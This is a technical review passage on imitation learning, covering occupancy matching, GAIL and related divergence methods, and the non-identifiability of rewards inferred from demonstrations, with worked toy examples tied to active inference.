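Ho and Ermon describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s)

The long-run version of the occupancy measure is the share of time the expert spends on each pair of state and action. In the three-cell corridor of the previous section, the softmax expert spends 0.008 of its time in cell 1, 0.108 in cell 2 and 0.884 in cell 3. It moves left on 11.6 per cent of its visits to cell 3, so the pair "cell 3, left" has a share of 0.884 × 0.116, or 0.103. Dividing 0.103 by 0.884 recovers the 11.6 per cent. In general, only one policy produces a given occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has also copied the expert's policy.

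Ho and Ermon connect this to IRL through a constrained problem:

maximise H(π) subject to ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every s and a

Here H(π) is the entropy of the learner's choices, and ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier that penalizes violating it, and these multipliers are the costs (negative rewards) that maximum-entropy IRL finds. IRL finds the multipliers first, then the policy they imply, but one can also solve for the policy directly.

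Exact matching is a bad idea when the number of recordings is limited. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the recordings, and the constraints would prevent the learner from ever visiting those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty that grows smoothly with the difference between the two measures.

### The adversarial loop

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) minimises

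D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences of ρ_π and ρ_E from their average, and λ sets the weight of the policy's entropy. Nobody can calculate D_JS directly in a large environment, but a classifier can estimate it. The classifier D(s, a) gives the probability that a pair came from the learner, and training maximises

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

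At its maximum this equals the divergence, apart from a constant. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Let the learner act in the environment and record what it does.
2. Update the classifier to distinguish these recordings from the expert's.
3. Improve the learner by reinforcement learning, with log D(s, a) as the cost, while limiting how far its policy can move in one update.

The corridor example shows how the cost changes during training. For simplicity, suppose the classifier takes only the cell as input. A learner that moves at random spends a third of its time in each cell, so the best classifier gives costs of −0.02 in cell 1, −0.28 in cell 2 and −1.30 in cell 3. The learner therefore moves towards cell 3. If it then always stays there, the cost in cell 3 rises to −0.63 and the costs in the other two cells become far lower, so it starts to leave. When the learner spends the same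 share of its time in each cell as the expert does, the classifier does no better than chance and the cost is log ½ in every cell.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, including the three that Shin and colleagues later used for active inference. GAIL always did better than behaviour cloning on those three. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the simulator, about as much as it took to train the experts on the true reward.

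Prior preference learning did not beat cloning, but Shin and colleagues did not compare it with an adversarial method, so this does not show that GAIL is better. The data also differed. Ho and Ermon's recordings had about 50 state-action pairs each, which makes cloning hard, whereas Shin and colleagues had 5,000 pairs of observations.

### Which divergence to minimise

Other measures of difference give other algorithms. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, put several of them in a common form:

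| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | KL(π_E(a\|s) ‖ π(a\|s)), averaged over the expert's states |
| GAIL | D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π) |
| Adversarial IRL | KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) |
| FAIRL | KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) |

FAIRL is a variant of adversarial IRL with the KL divergence reversed. The direction matters when experts do a task in more than one way. Suppose they pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. A learner that always goes left has a KL(learner ‖ expert) of 0.69, but its KL(expert ‖ learner) is infinite because it never goes right. A learner that goes left, right and straight into the obstacle a third of the time each has a KL(expert ‖ learner) of 0.41, but its KL(learner ‖ expert) is infinite because the experts never go straight. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues for KL(learner ‖ expert)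 for this reason, and reports that minimizing it imitated such experts more reliably than GAIL or behavioral cloning. The risk term in EFE is a KL divergence in the same direction.

Cloning differs from the other methods in another way. It looks only at states the expert visited, while a method that matches occupancy counts time spent anywhere else as a mismatch. To find out whether this or the direction of the divergence explains the failures of cloning, Ghasemipour and colleagues compared it with both directions on four simulated robots. With four expert trajectories, of which they kept every twentieth step, the average returns were:

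| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| Adversarial IRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

FAIRL uses the same direction of KL divergence as cloning and did about as well as adversarial IRL, so the direction cannot explain why cloning scored lower. Ghasemipour and colleagues regard the evidence as conclusive that matching the expert's states explains the gap. They are probably right, although both adversarial methods also trained by interacting with the environment and cloning did not. Cloning's results were also erratic. Its score on Walker fell from 1,804 with four trajectories to 726 with 32, which suggests that better tuning could have narrowed the gap.

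All of these divergences ignore how far apart two states are. If the expert always stays in cell 3, the KL divergence is infinite whether the learner always stays in cell 2 or in cell 1. Optimal transport measures how far the learner's visits would have to move to match the expert's, so it gives distances of one cell and two cells, respectively. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the choice of discrepancy as the main design decision in imitation by occupancy matching. However, optimal transport needs a sensible distance between states. According to *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), a poor one makes the objective jump abruptly as the policy changes.

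### Expected free energy as a divergence from the expert

When the agent sees the state, EFE reduces to risk. If the agent's model is also correct, and its preference is the expert's distribution over next states, p_E, then

EFE(s, a) = KL(P(s′|s, a) ‖ p_E(s′)) = −E[log p_E(s′)] − H(P(s′|s, a))

An agent that minimises EFE therefore matches its next state to the expert's. The first part of the last expression is a cross-entropy, which is the negative of pragmatic value. The second part is the epistemic value, which here is just the entropy of the outcome.

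An agent that maximizes only pragmatic value does not match the expert's distribution, because cross-entropy is lowest when the agent is always in the expert's most common state. The table compares two ways of behaving in the corridor, where the preference is the long-run share of time the expert spends in each state. The figures are in nats, which measure information using natural logarithms.

| | Cross-entropy | Entropy of its own shares | KL divergence |
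|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Always staying in cell 3 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.123 |

An agent that stays in one cell scores better than the expert itself when imitation is measured by cross-entropy with the expert's distribution. The KL divergence ranks the expert higher because it also rewards spreading visits over the cells.

Staying put happens to be the best policy in the corridor, where only cell 3 has a reward, but it can be a bad policy in other tasks. Suppose a hypothetical expert delivery robot spends 60 per cent of its time at the charger, 30 per cent on the road and 10 per cent at customers' doors. Its own behaviour has a cross-entropy of 0.90, while sitting at the charger all day has one of 0.51, so an agent that minimised cross-entropy would stay at the charger and make no deliveries.

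The full EFE would not correct this robot's behavior if its actions had predictable results. The KL divergence in the table compares shares of time over a whole run, whereas an active inference agent scores each future step separately. At each step it predicts a single state with certainty, so the entropy of the outcome is zero and the EFE again equals the cross-entropy. A local preference solves this problem if the state includes the battery's charge, because the expert leaves when the battery is full and the robot learns to prefer doing the same.

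This also explains why the epistemic term hardly mattered in the classic control tests. Those simulators are deterministic, so the exact term is zero. Shin and colleagues estimated it with networks that were still learning, and their tests therefore measured the effect of the model's errors. They had to clip the estimate to keep training stable. Their CartPole agent learned faster at first without the term, which they attribute to the untrained model.

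*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) similarly contrasts active inference with matching a distribution. It describes active inference as maximising the probability of the agent's inputs, which leads the agent to settle in a smaller range of situations. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) proposes replacing the two usual free energies with a single KL divergence that covers both perception and action.

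### Entropy of outcomes and entropy of the policy

The entropy in EFE measures how uncertain the result of an action is, whereas the entropy H(π) in GAIL and maximum-entropy IRL measures how much the agent varies its actions. The two can favour different behaviour, although both appear as a bonus for randomness.

On the colour machine of the previous section, the expert's choices gave green 66 per cent of the time. Suppose one agent always presses the button that gives each colour half the time, and another picks at random between the button that always gives green and the one that always gives red. Their colours are indistinguishable. Suppose also that the machine later acquires a second button that always gives green, and that a third agent picks at random between the two green ones. With the preference unchanged, the scores are as follows, with lower ones better:

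| Agent | KL of its colours from the expert's | Average EFE of its actions | Average EFE minus policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half button | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Random: green or red | 0.054 | 0.747 | 0.054 |
| Random: two green buttons | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.278 |

Averaging EFE over actions doesn't count the second agent's variety, because the result of each button is certain. Subtracting the policy's entropy corrects this, but it also counts variety in the third agent's actions that doesn't show in the colours. The policy's entropy equals the entropy of the colours only when each action has one result and no two actions have the same result.

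In Shin and colleagues' derivation, the EFE of a stochastic policy is the average EFE of its actions minus the policy's entropy, H(π). Their Q-learning agent chooses the single best action, apart from occasional random ones to explore, so the entropy term disappears.

Which entropy belongs in the objective depends on what the learner must match. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) minimises the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories of states and actions. The environment's transition probabilities are the same in both distributions and cancel, which leaves a learned reward plus the policy's entropy. The policy's entropy may not matter much in practice. Ho and Ermon set its weight, λ, to zero on every task except the reaching arm, where a value of 0.001 helped slightly.

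### Matching states or transitions

An imitator can't match the expert's state-action pairs if the demonstrations don't include actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) therefore trains GAIL's classifier on pairs of successive states, (s, s′), and keeps the rest of the training loop. This method, GAIfO, did about as well as methods that had the expert's actions. It does not always recover the expert's policy, because different actions can have the same effect, but those differences don't change what happens in the environment.

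Matching single states is weaker than matching transitions. Two runners who circle a track in opposite directions spend the same share of time at every point, so their state distributions are identical even though they share no transitions. Torabi and colleagues note that imitating the state distribution may fail on such cyclic tasks. It can still be enough when the state includes velocity, or when only the destination matters. Ghasemipour and colleagues taught a simulated arm to push an object by matching a state distribution they had drawn by hand, without any expert. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on a teacher's trajectories, also classifies single frames of joint positions.

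A learner matches the expert's distribution only over the features its classifier receives as input. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies distribution matching to language models and reduces each response to a few features before classifying it. The classifier cannot distinguish responses with the same features, so the model can differ from the human writers in every other respect.

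The learner may also be unable to make the expert's transitions, for example because its legs are shorter. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions its body can make, and gives those more weight.

The closest relative of a local preference in this literature is *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021). Its method, FORM, trains one network to predict the expert's next observation, as Shin and colleagues did, and another to predict the learner's. The reward for a transition is

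log p_E(o′|o) − log p_π(o′|o)

Neither network is given the actions, so the second term covers all the variation in the learner's outcomes, whether it comes from the environment or from the learner's choices. On average, the reward is minus the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over the next observation. On the colour machine, it would give the first two agents the same score. FORM thus includes what EFE leaves out in a deterministic environment, but it needs a second network that must be updated as the learner changes. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that predicting the next observation from the current one also made FORM less sensitive than GAIfO to irrelevant differences between the expert's surroundings and the learner's.

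### A reward learned once or retrained against the learner

Shin and colleagues freeze their preference network before the agent starts to practise, while an adversarial method retrains its classifier throughout. Freezing makes the reinforcement learning problem easier because the reward for a given move stays the same, whereas an adversarial learner's reward changes as the classifier is retrained. If the classifier becomes too good, it also gives all the learner's attempts equally low scores, so the reward no longer shows which attempts were better.

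Nothing corrects a frozen reward where the expert left no data, so an agent can exploit the reward's errors there. For example, the driving agent of Kwon and colleagues learned a preference that favoured states with an obstacle ahead. A retrained classifier would have been trained on the agent's own collisions, labelled as non-expert behaviour, and would have lowered the reward for them. Retraining can also help with compounding errors, because the classifier learns about the unfamiliar states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

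Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, tried to make a fixed reward informative away from the data. They added different amounts of random noise to the expert's transitions and trained a network to estimate the log-density at each noise level, up to a constant. The result is in effect a prior preference over transitions. The estimate at the highest noise level extends far enough from the data to guide an untrained agent. As the agent improves, the algorithm switches to lower noise levels, and it switches back if performance drops.

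They compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a successor of GAIfO, on a simulated humanoid that learned from motion-capture recordings. The table gives the average error in the humanoid's pose over five runs:

| Motion | Recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
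| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR performed about as well as the classifier-based method when it had many recordings, but worse when it had only one. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to estimate the expert's whole distribution, whereas a classifier only has to distinguish two sets of data. NEAR's movements were closer to the expert's in smoothness on four of the six motions.

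NEAR was still somewhat unstable, since its return often dropped when the algorithm switched to a sharper reward. Both methods also tended to get stuck when the recordings contained transitions in both directions between the same two poses. An agent that rocks back and forth between them never leaves the expert's data, so a reward for single transitions does little to discourage this.

A frozen reward also has the advantage of still existing after training. *f-IRL* (2020) points out that a perfect adversarial classifier ends up outputting ½ everywhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that even before then, the classifier's output depends on the current learner as well as the expert, so one cannot read it as the expert's reward.

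### Coupled random expert distillation

*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) introduces CDRED, which retrains its reward against the learner without a classifier. CDRED builds the reward from separate estimates of how familiar a situation is to the expert and to the learner. Like R-AIF, it works on the latent states of a world model, but it uses no reward from the environment, and the paper does not mention active inference.

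To estimate familiarity, CDRED uses five networks with random, fixed weights. A predictor network learns to reproduce their outputs on a set of data, and its error is small on inputs that resemble the data and large on others. One predictor trains on the expert's latent states and actions and a second on the learner's. With b_E and b_π for their errors, after a correction based on how often each input has occurred, the reward is proportional to

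0.2 · b_π − 0.8 · b_E

The learner gets more reward in states the expert visited often, plus a smaller bonus for states it has rarely visited itself. The bonus matters most early in training, because it encourages the learner to explore even when it is so far from the expert's data that the expert's predictor may rate every state as equally unfamiliar.

The formula resembles the reward in adversarial IRL with a perfect classifier, log ρ_E − log ρ_π, which *Braxlines* (2021) gives for states. The average of that reward is −KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), so maximising it means matching the expert. CDRED weights the two terms 4 to 1 instead of equally. If its errors measured log-densities exactly, the learner's shares would be proportional to the fourth power of the expert's, which in the corridor would put it in cell 3 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The errors only roughly approximate log-densities,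 but the weights place CDRED between matching the expert and seeking the expert's most common behaviour.

Li and colleagues compared CDRED with their own earlier system, IQ-MPC, which also plans with a world model but trains its value network adversarially. Each method received 100 expert trajectories per task. The success rates on six Meta-World tasks, averaged over three runs, were:

| Task | CDRED | IQ-MPC | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
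|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Pick from a bin | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Reach past a wall | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Pull with a stick | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Push with a stick | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Kick a ball into a goal | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

IQ-Learn, which learns long-run values directly from demonstrations, had no world model in this comparison but beat IQ-MPC on five of the six tasks. A world model therefore helps little if the learning signal is unstable. These agents observed exact positions, so the results don't show how CDRED would compare with R-AIF or MYOE, which worked from images and had far fewer demonstrations.

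CDRED and IQ-MPC did equally well on three of six tasks, most of which involve simulated walking and running. On two others, IQ-MPC learned the task and then lost it during long training, and on the last its critic became too powerful for the policy to learn from. CDRED avoided both problems. Its average gradients, which determine the size of each training update, were between about 170 and 17,000 times smaller than IQ-MPC's. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but gradient size also depends on how each method scales its loss. The success rates and the long training runs are better evidence.

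CDRED reached expert-level performance with five demonstrations on the two tasks where Li and colleagues tried so few. Without the second predictor, it learned more slowly on simple tasks and did worse on complex ones. Estimating familiarity from raw observations instead of latent states failed completely when the observations had many dimensions. Extending Shin and colleagues' preference network from a handful of numbers to a complicated body would run into the same difficulty.

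## What demonstrations leave undetermined about preferences

Shin and colleagues conclude that a learned preference makes inverse reinforcement learning "free from an ill-posed state". A single distribution fits the expert's recordings best, but infinitely many rewards explain those recordings equally well, and a convention selects the one that corresponds to this distribution.

### One reward from a large family

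Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole family for a softmax expert in a known environment. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the expert's policy π and has v as its soft value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Even a perfect record of the policy therefore gives no information about v. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so n numbers remain free.

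In the three-cell corridor, the expert earns 2 whenever it ends a step in cell 3. Its behaviour determines only three numbers, but six rewards have to be found. The table gives the rewards for three choices of v, and all three sets of rewards produce exactly the same behaviour.

| Move | v = 0 everywhere | v = the expert's true values | v = 10 in cell 1, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | −1.219 | 0 | 3.781 |
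| 1 → 2 | −0.350 | 0 | 9.650 |
| 2 → 1 | −2.957 | 0 | −7.957 |
| 2 → 3 | −0.053 | 2 | −0.053 |
| 3 → 2 | −2.158 | 0 | −2.158 |
| 3 → 3 | −0.123 | 2 | −0.123 |

The first column of numbers contains the log-probabilities that a next-observation predictor learns, and the middle column contains the true reward. The rewards in the last column strongly penalize entering cell 1 and strongly reward leaving it, yet nobody could tell an expert with these rewards from the real one by watching.

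A local preference is in the first column because p̃(o′|o) must sum to one for every current observation o, which gives one condition per state, exactly enough to fix the n free numbers. Another normalisation would also give a unique reward, but a different one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes two standard normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) has the researcher supply the normalisation, for instance by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action, and then finds the reward that satisfies it. Rawat and Rust call log π(a|s) a "trivial estimator" of the reward because it fits any behaviour perfectly, and in the corridor the local preference is this same estimator.

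Setting v to zero implies that the expert acts only for the next step, because no state then offers better prospects than any other. Cao and colleagues likewise point out that assuming a constant value function amounts to treating the expert as myopic. The learned preference therefore represents an expert who crossed the corridor to reach a reward as one who simply likes moving right.

A global preference is normalised only once, which removes a single additive constant. This is the only ambiguity that normalisation resolves harmlessly, at least in tasks of fixed length.

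### When the ambiguity matters

A researcher does not need to choose between these rewards if they all lead to the same behaviour in the setting where the learner will use them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the ambiguity left by each kind of data with the ambiguity that does not matter for each use of a reward. For a learner that maximises reward in the unchanged corridor with the expert's discount factor, the three columns are interchangeable because they differ only by potential-based shaping. Shin and colleagues recorded their expert on the same control tasks in which they tested their agents, so this ambiguity was unlikely to harm the agents' performance much.

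Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the result of an action, which leaves the reward even less determined because behaviour reveals only the average reward of each action. On the prize machine, where the left button pays out one time in ten, an average of 10 for pressing left could come from 100 for winning and 0 for losing, or from 0 for winning and 11.1 for losing. Assuming that the reward depends only on the outcome rules out the second possibility, since the right button, which always loses, would then earn 11.1 every time and the expert would press it.

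Recorded trajectories also leave the reward undetermined wherever the expert never goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, showing that for a fixed environment, the data determine the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward for things the expert never does. More recordings make the estimate of the policy more accurate, but they do not narrow the family of possible rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how the accuracy of the policy estimate carries over to the reward.

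Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different results in a new environment, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average value there. The proof relies on allowing the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state together.

Preferences over observations are less flexible because they ignore the action, but this can help when the controls change. Suppose someone swaps the corridor's controls, so that the left button moves the agent right. An agent that maximises a cloned policy's log-probabilities will keep pressing the right button, walk to cell 1 and stay there. An agent with the local preference will still head for cell 3 once it has relearned the buttons.

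### A new door and a blocked cell

With the controls restored, adding a one-way door from cell 1 to cell 3 doubles the discounted reward an agent can earn from cell 1, from 2 to 4. A softmax expert would use the door 78 per cent of the time.

The local preference was learned without data on this move. A predictor that counts the expert's moves gives it a probability of zero, so the agent never uses the door. A neural network would give it some arbitrary probability, and the agent would take the door only if that probability were above 0.73, which is higher than the probability of either move the expert made from cell 1. No probability would be right, because with the expert's original values the shaped reward for the door is 2 + 0.5 × 4.246 − 2.438 = 1.685, and the logarithm of a probability cannot be positive.

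The second test removes the door and blocks cell 3, so moving right from cell 2 has no effect. Neither remaining cell gives any reward, so an agent with the true reward would be indifferent between them. But an agent whose global preference is the expert's long-run share of time in each cell would strongly prefer cell 2, because the expert spent almost 14 times as long there as in cell 1, a difference of 2.6 nats in log-probability. This agent goes to cell 2 and stays there, although the expert only spent time in cell 2 because that cell was next to the reward.

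A local preference could in principle get this right. If the network gave staying in cell 2 its correct shaped reward, −2.088, the agent would be indifferent between staying in cell 1 and moving to cell 2, because both would have a discounted total of −2.438. However, the expert never stayed in cell 2 either, so the network again has to extrapolate the reward.

### The strength of a preference

Suppose an expert ignores information gain and chooses by a softmax over pragmatic value with precision ζ. Doubling every log-preference and halving ζ leaves its choice probabilities unchanged, so only the product of ζ and the log-preferences can be inferred from its behaviour.

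Epistemic value can separate preference strength from precision because it does not grow with the preference. Suppose one agent in the lamp example prefers green to red by 4 to 1 and has a precision of 10, while another prefers green by 16 to 1 and has a precision of 5. Suppose also that the machine has a third button that turns the lamp green half the time, whatever the machine's condition. Both agents choose the demo button, which gives green 70 per cent of the time, over this third button in 94 per cent of cases. But between the demo button and the informative test button, the first agent picks the test 71 per cent of the time and the second 28 per cent.

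This works only if the expert values information exactly as in expected free energy, where one nat of information is worth one unit of log-preference. If the weight on the expert's curiosity is unknown, there are three unknowns but only two measurements, so the ambiguity returns.

Identifying a reward from demonstrations also requires an expert who makes mistakes, and makes worse mistakes less often. An expert who always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that its conditions for identifying a reward extend from softmax experts to a wider class of smoothly varying policies, but not to greedy experts, whether or not they occasionally act at random. Many trained reinforcement learning agents, a common source of demonstrations,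 are greedy in one of these two ways.

### One choice, three beliefs

So far the researcher has known what the expert believes. Without that knowledge, even the direction of a preference can be uncertain. Suppose an agent with a precision of 1 chooses action a over action b 73.1 per cent of the time, and each action leads to an outcome that is either "good" or "bad". A softmax gives this percentage when the expected free energy of a is lower by exactly 1. Three sets of beliefs explain it:

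| Believed chance of "good" after a | Believed chance of "good" after b | Preference P̃(good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.881 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.982 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.119 |

In each row the two predictions are equally uncertain, so their entropies cancel and the actions differ only in pragmatic value. They differ by log [P̃(good)/P̃(bad)] times the difference between the two chances. In the first row the chances differ by 0.5, so the logarithm must be 2, which makes P̃(good) 0.881. An agent that sees less difference between the actions needs a stronger preference to make the same choices. In the last row the agent prefers the bad outcome and believes that a makes it more likely. The short gaps between cars in the driver study are ambiguous in the same way.

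A researcher can sometimes learn about people's preferences without knowing their beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies an economic model in which attention takes effort and people decide how much to give before they choose. In the version without hidden differences between people, a researcher can recover one part of the preferences and the parameter that governs attention, even if people's beliefs are wrong and unknown to the researcher. Without knowing the beliefs, the researcher can recover only some features of the other part. If all the preferences are known, the researcher can infer the beliefs from the choices.

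### Why the simplest explanation may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour need not be the true one. They split an explanation into a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and false beliefs. Any reward can then explain any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

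"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures the simplicity of an explanation of someone's behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The paper constructs useless explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed policy. In another, the person greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do. The second is uncomfortably close to prior preference learning, since a local preference is a graded reward for doing what the expert did.

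Reversing both the reward and how well the person pursues it also leaves the behaviour unchanged. A person who pursues a reward competently acts exactly like one who has the opposite reward and pursues it as badly as possible. The reversal adds only a few symbols to the program, so we cannot choose between a reward and its negative by preferring the simpler explanation. The first and last rows of the belief table are a similar pair, in which the agent's beliefs are reversed.

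Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. Without these assumptions, an assistant that acts on its guess risks a large shortfall, because whatever it does, some reward in the range considered would make its shortfall at least half of the largest one possible.

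The weakest step in this argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation is not the shortest. If it were the shortest, simplicity would still pick it out. Their reason is that a full account of human biases contains a great deal of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible explanation would have to specify by how much. But human behaviour is itself complicated, so a complicated mixture of wants and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. An argument like theirs would also count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a bare list of events.

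This objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as short as the original, however long the original is. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, contrasts preferences with physics, where a physicist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. But someone who wants to help a person has to know which of two opposite preferences the person has, even if both predict the same behaviour.

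*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and looks for modest assumptions that avoid it. Its method learns a person's biases from behaviour in several tasks, which helps if the person plans in a similar way in each. Similar planning alone would still allow the reversed reward, so the method also needs another assumption. In a version that Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, it starts from a planner that is rational apart from random errors and then adjusts it to fit the person's systematic mistakes.

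Active inference models already make strong assumptions of this kind. Assuming that the expert minimises expected free energy rules out planners that pursue their goals as badly as possible, but it does not rule out reversed beliefs.

### Curiosity that looks like a preference

Active inference adds its own confound, because an expert may look at something either because it likes the sight or because it needs the information. If the lamp agent that prefers green by 4 to 1 has a precision of 10, an observer who left epistemic value out of the model would infer that it prefers red, with P̃(red) = 0.61.

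A network that predicts the expert's next observation cannot distinguish observations the expert wants for their own sake from those it seeks for information. Suppose a technician checks a pressure gauge before every repair. The gauge appears often in the recordings, so the learned preference favours looking at it. A robot with this preference would keep looking at the gauge even after someone connected the reading directly to its controller.

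The driver models err in the other direction by assigning no value to looking for information, even though Wei and colleagues describe the observation-noise term in their driver's expected free energy as information-seeking.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling the lamp agent that the machine works. Pressing the test button would then give the agent no new information, but would still turn the lamp green 90 per cent of the time. An agent that likes green would press it in 94 per cent of cases, while one that likes red would do so in only 29 per cent. Recordings of uninformed agents would not reveal this difference, however many there were.

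### Priors on accurate beliefs

The accuracy prior that Wei and colleagues used for drivers and robots works well for ruling out grossly false beliefs. If the first row of the belief table is correct and the agent sees the result of each action, the reversed belief gives each outcome a log probability that is 0.55 nats lower, on average, than the correct belief does. With the prior's weight λ set to 1, a hundred outcomes are more than enough to rule out the reversed belief.

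Mild errors are harder to detect. The belief in the middle row is worse by only 0.035 nats per outcome, so a hundred outcomes favour the accurate belief by about 34 to 1. If the agent held the middle belief, those odds would favour the wrong answer, and the researcher would report a preference of 0.881 instead of 0.982.

Wei and colleagues claim only that the prior reduces the confusion between high rewards and optimistic beliefs "to some extent". In their grid, the prior made the learned reward much more accurate, but the expert was a simulated agent with no false beliefs to recover. The prior also does not constrain v, which stays undetermined even when the researcher knows exactly what the expert believes.

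### Other environments, deadlines and simpler rewards

To find v, a researcher has to separate what the expert gains now from what it expects to gain later. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two softmax experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, provided their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. In the corridor, an expert with a discount factor of zero would move right from cell 1 only half the time, since neither move earns anything immediately. The original expert moves right 70.5 per cent of the time, and the difference must come from what it expects to gain later.

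This theorem assumes the researcher knows both exact policies and the discount factors. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. It is also hard to find two people who want exactly the same thing. Observing one person in two environments is more realistic, and Rawat and Rust recommend such experiments to researchers who have the "luxury" of running them.

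A deadline can have the same effect with a single expert in a single environment. On its last move, the expert has no future to consider, so its choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known reward for where it finishes. Earlier moves then show how much the future matters. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which this identifies a reward that does not change with time. The corridor satisfies them with a deadline of only three moves, if the expert starts in cell 1. The researcher needs many such runs and has to record the time remaining. A preference network that takes only the current observation as input would average the expert's last moves with its earlier ones.

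Restricting the reward can work without any new data. Suppose that the reward depends only on the cell the expert is in, and that the researcher knows γ. Both moves from a cell must then have the same reward, which gives equations for v. From cell 1, the log-probabilities of the two moves differ by 0.869, so v₂ − v₁ must be 0.869/0.5 = 1.738. From cell 2, the difference of 2.904 makes v₃ − v₁ equal to 5.808. Setting v₁ to zero and using Cao and colleagues' formula gives these rewards:

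| Cell | Reward for being there |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.219 |
| 2 | −1.219 |
| 3 | 2.781 |

Cells 1 and 2 have equal rewards, and cell 3 is worth 4 more. This agrees with the true reward because, when γ is 0.5, a reward of 2 for arriving in cell 3 equals a reward of 4 for being there one step later. An agent with these rewards would use the new door and, if cell 3 were blocked, would have no preference among the other cells. The same correction would apply to any local preference learned in a deterministic task, provided the expert chose actions by a softmax and the reward depended only on the state.

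For deterministic tasks, Cao and colleagues prove that this method identifies the reward, up to a constant, if and only if chains of "linked" states connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. All three cells of the corridor are connected in this way. The tiles of a chequerboard are not connected if the agent must step to a neighbouring tile every time, because each step takes it to a tile of the other colour. Adding c to the reward of every white tile and subtracting c/γ from that of every black one does not change the agent's behaviour, so the recordings cannot show which colour it prefers.

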